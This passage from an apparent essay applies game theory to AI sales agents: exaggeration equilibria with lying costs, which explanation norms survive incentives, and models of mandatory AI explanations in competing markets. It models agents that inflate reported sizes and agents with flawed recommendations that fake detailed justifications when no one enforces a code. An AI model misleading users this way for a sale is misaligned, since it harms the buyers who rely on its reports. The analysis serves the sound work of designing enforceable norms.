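With $b=0.1$ and $k=1$, most agents add about 0.1 to the true size, though those with the smallest sizes add less. Users subtract the exaggeration and buy exactly the right pump. This stops working near the top of the range, where agents run out of larger sizes to claim. In the equilibrium that Kartik focuses on, every agent with a size above about 0.86 claims size 1. The user's average loss is 0.0002, compared with 0.031 when exaggerating carried no penalty and the agent used two grades. The agent's average loss also falls, from 0.041 to 0.019.

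Kartik shows that pooling at the top remains however large $k$ is, provided that types have an upper limit and the truth carries the smallest penalty. Messages approach the truth as $k$ grows. As $k$ shrinks, they become extremely inflated and agents pool over almost the whole range of types.

An honest agent misleads users who expect these exaggerations. If it truthfully reports a size of 0.5, the user assumes the real size is 0.4 and buys a pump that is too small. The true report is deceptive by Sobel's definition, whereas a false report of 0.6 would have led the user to the correct size. The agent therefore can't be truthful and also give the user an accurate belief just by choosing its words. A developer could achieve both by convincing users that its system doesn't exaggerate. It might want to do so because this would cut the agent's average loss from 0.019 to 0.010, mostly by ending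 exaggerations that users already correct for.

### Which norms can survive

Even if an equilibrium doesn't determine what agents ought to do, a game theorist can still object to norms that ignore incentives. Suppose a code of conduct tells agents to give a detailed case only when the recommendation is sound. If faking such a case takes no effort and nobody enforces the code, every flawed agent will break it. Publishing the code then harms users who trust it, even though the behaviour it describes is good. At $p=0.4$, a user who trusts the code follows every recommendation and loses 0.2 on average, whereas a user who had never heard of it would decline them all and lose nothing.

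The model can also help choose between norms that seem equally good. An agent could have a duty to prove that a recommendation is sound, or a duty to warn when it is flawed. At $p=0.6$, with the original efforts, proof leads to the separating equilibrium, where the user gets 0.6 and the agent 0.48. Suppose instead that warnings take no effort and that the expected penalty for hiding a flaw is more than a sale is worth. Agents with flawed recommendations then warn, agents with sound ones are brief, and the user follows every brief explanation. The user still gets 0.6, but the agent's payoff rises from 0.48 to 0.6 because no agent spends effort on proof or incurs the penalty.

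Silence means opposite things under the two duties. Under a duty to prove, a user who hears only the efficiency rating should decline, and under an enforced duty to warn, the same user should buy. If the duty to warn isn't enforced, the user learns nothing about the recommendation from the rating. Users therefore need to know which duty applies and whether anyone enforces it. They need this even when an agent has good intentions if honest and self-interested agents use the same words, because users can respond only to the mixture of agents they face.

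Searle's view still captures something that a lying cost leaves out. An agent with a lying cost of 1.2 tells the truth when a sale is worth 1 and lies when it is worth 2, so its honesty depends on how much it gains by lying. People who regard truthfulness as a commitment mean that they wouldn't lie in either case. The rule that removes false messages represents this better, but it assumes the commitment without explaining why anyone would keep it.

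### When the law requires explanations

Laws can also create norms about explaining, and *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* is a test of how much we can learn about them from an equilibrium. In the 2025 published version, Behnam Mohammadi and three co-authors judge policies by consumer surplus, roughly what customers gain minus what they pay. They find that requiring two competing firms to explain their AI systems fully can leave customers worse off, and that flexible rules do better than either full transparency or no regulation. Davis's reason, in *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, is that customers may prefer one or both firms to explain less, because this encourages the firms to offer better products.

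An earlier version of the paper sets out such a market in full. Two firms sell a product that relies on AI, such as a loan. Each chooses a quality $q$, which costs it $\beta q^2$, and then a price $P$. To a customer, the product is worth

$$V+\theta q-P-\tau(1-\xi)\,|x-e|.$$

Here $V$ is a basic value large enough that everyone buys from one of the firms, and $\theta$ is how much the customer cares about quality. The last term is the loss from an explanation that doesn't suit the customer. It depends on the distance between the kind of explanation the customer wants ($x$) and the kind the firm gives ($e$). It shrinks as the level of explanation $\xi$ rises from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ sets its size. Both $\theta$ and $x$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across customers. Explaining costs the firms nothing and has no effect on quality.

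When firms explain in different styles, each has some customers who prefer its style, which softens price competition. Full explanation makes both styles equally good for everyone, so firms can then differ only in quality and price. For firms with opposite styles and $\beta=1$, the next table compares full explanation with slightly less than full explanation ($\tau(1-\xi)=0.045$). The figures follow from the formula above, and the customers' average excludes $V$.

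| Level of explanation | Qualities | Prices | Firms' profits | Customers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.22 and 0 | 0.15 and 0.07 | 0.049 and 0.025 | −0.025 |
| Slightly less, equal qualities | 0.08 each | 0.045 each | 0.016 each | −0.015 |
| Slightly less, unequal qualities | 0.22 and 0 | 0.15 and 0.07 | 0.049 and 0.025 | −0.046 |

With slightly less than full explanation, there are two equilibria. In one, customers are better off than under full explanation, mainly because prices are much lower. In the other, prices and qualities stay the same and customers only get worse explanations. Both firms earn more in the equilibrium that is worse for customers, and Mohammadi and colleagues assume that firms choose the more profitable kind of market when they agree on which it is. So in this case, the argument against full explanation depends on which equilibrium the firms reach.

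The earlier version also claims that compulsory full explanation can drive both firms into losses and out of the market if customers care enough about explanations, but this doesn't fit the model's assumptions. At full explanation the last term of the formula is zero for both firms, so how much customers care about explanations can't affect either firm's profits. The equilibrium in the first row of the table exists for any value of $\tau$, and both firms make money in it.

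The best policy also depends on the objective. The earlier version judges policies by total welfare, which includes profits, and finds that a compulsory level of explanation, if well chosen, generally does at least as well as an optional one. In the published version, which counts only customers' welfare, flexible rules do better. The number of firms may matter too. Walter Zhang discusses a ban on opaque models for targeting customers in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*. He argues that such models can benefit customers when firms compete, but that a monopolist may use them to extract as much from customers as possible.

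The model's most important assumption for explanations is that customers value them as they would a convenient feature. In the model, an explanation never reveals that a product is wrong for the customer, and nobody can decline to buy. The recommendation example allows both, and there an informative explanation was worth up to 0.4 to the user. The model also measures the value of explanations by how much customers want them, although participants in Chan's loan experiment undervalued an explanation that would have helped them.

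Some reasons for requiring explanations don't depend on consumer surplus. The European Union's data protection law gives people rights to information about automated decisions that significantly affect them, and American law requires credit agencies to list the main factors that lowered a person's score. A rejected applicant may want that list to correct an error or challenge discrimination. If the rule raised the price of loans slightly for everyone else, the model could estimate the increase, but a legislature would still have to decide whether the applicant was owed an explanation.
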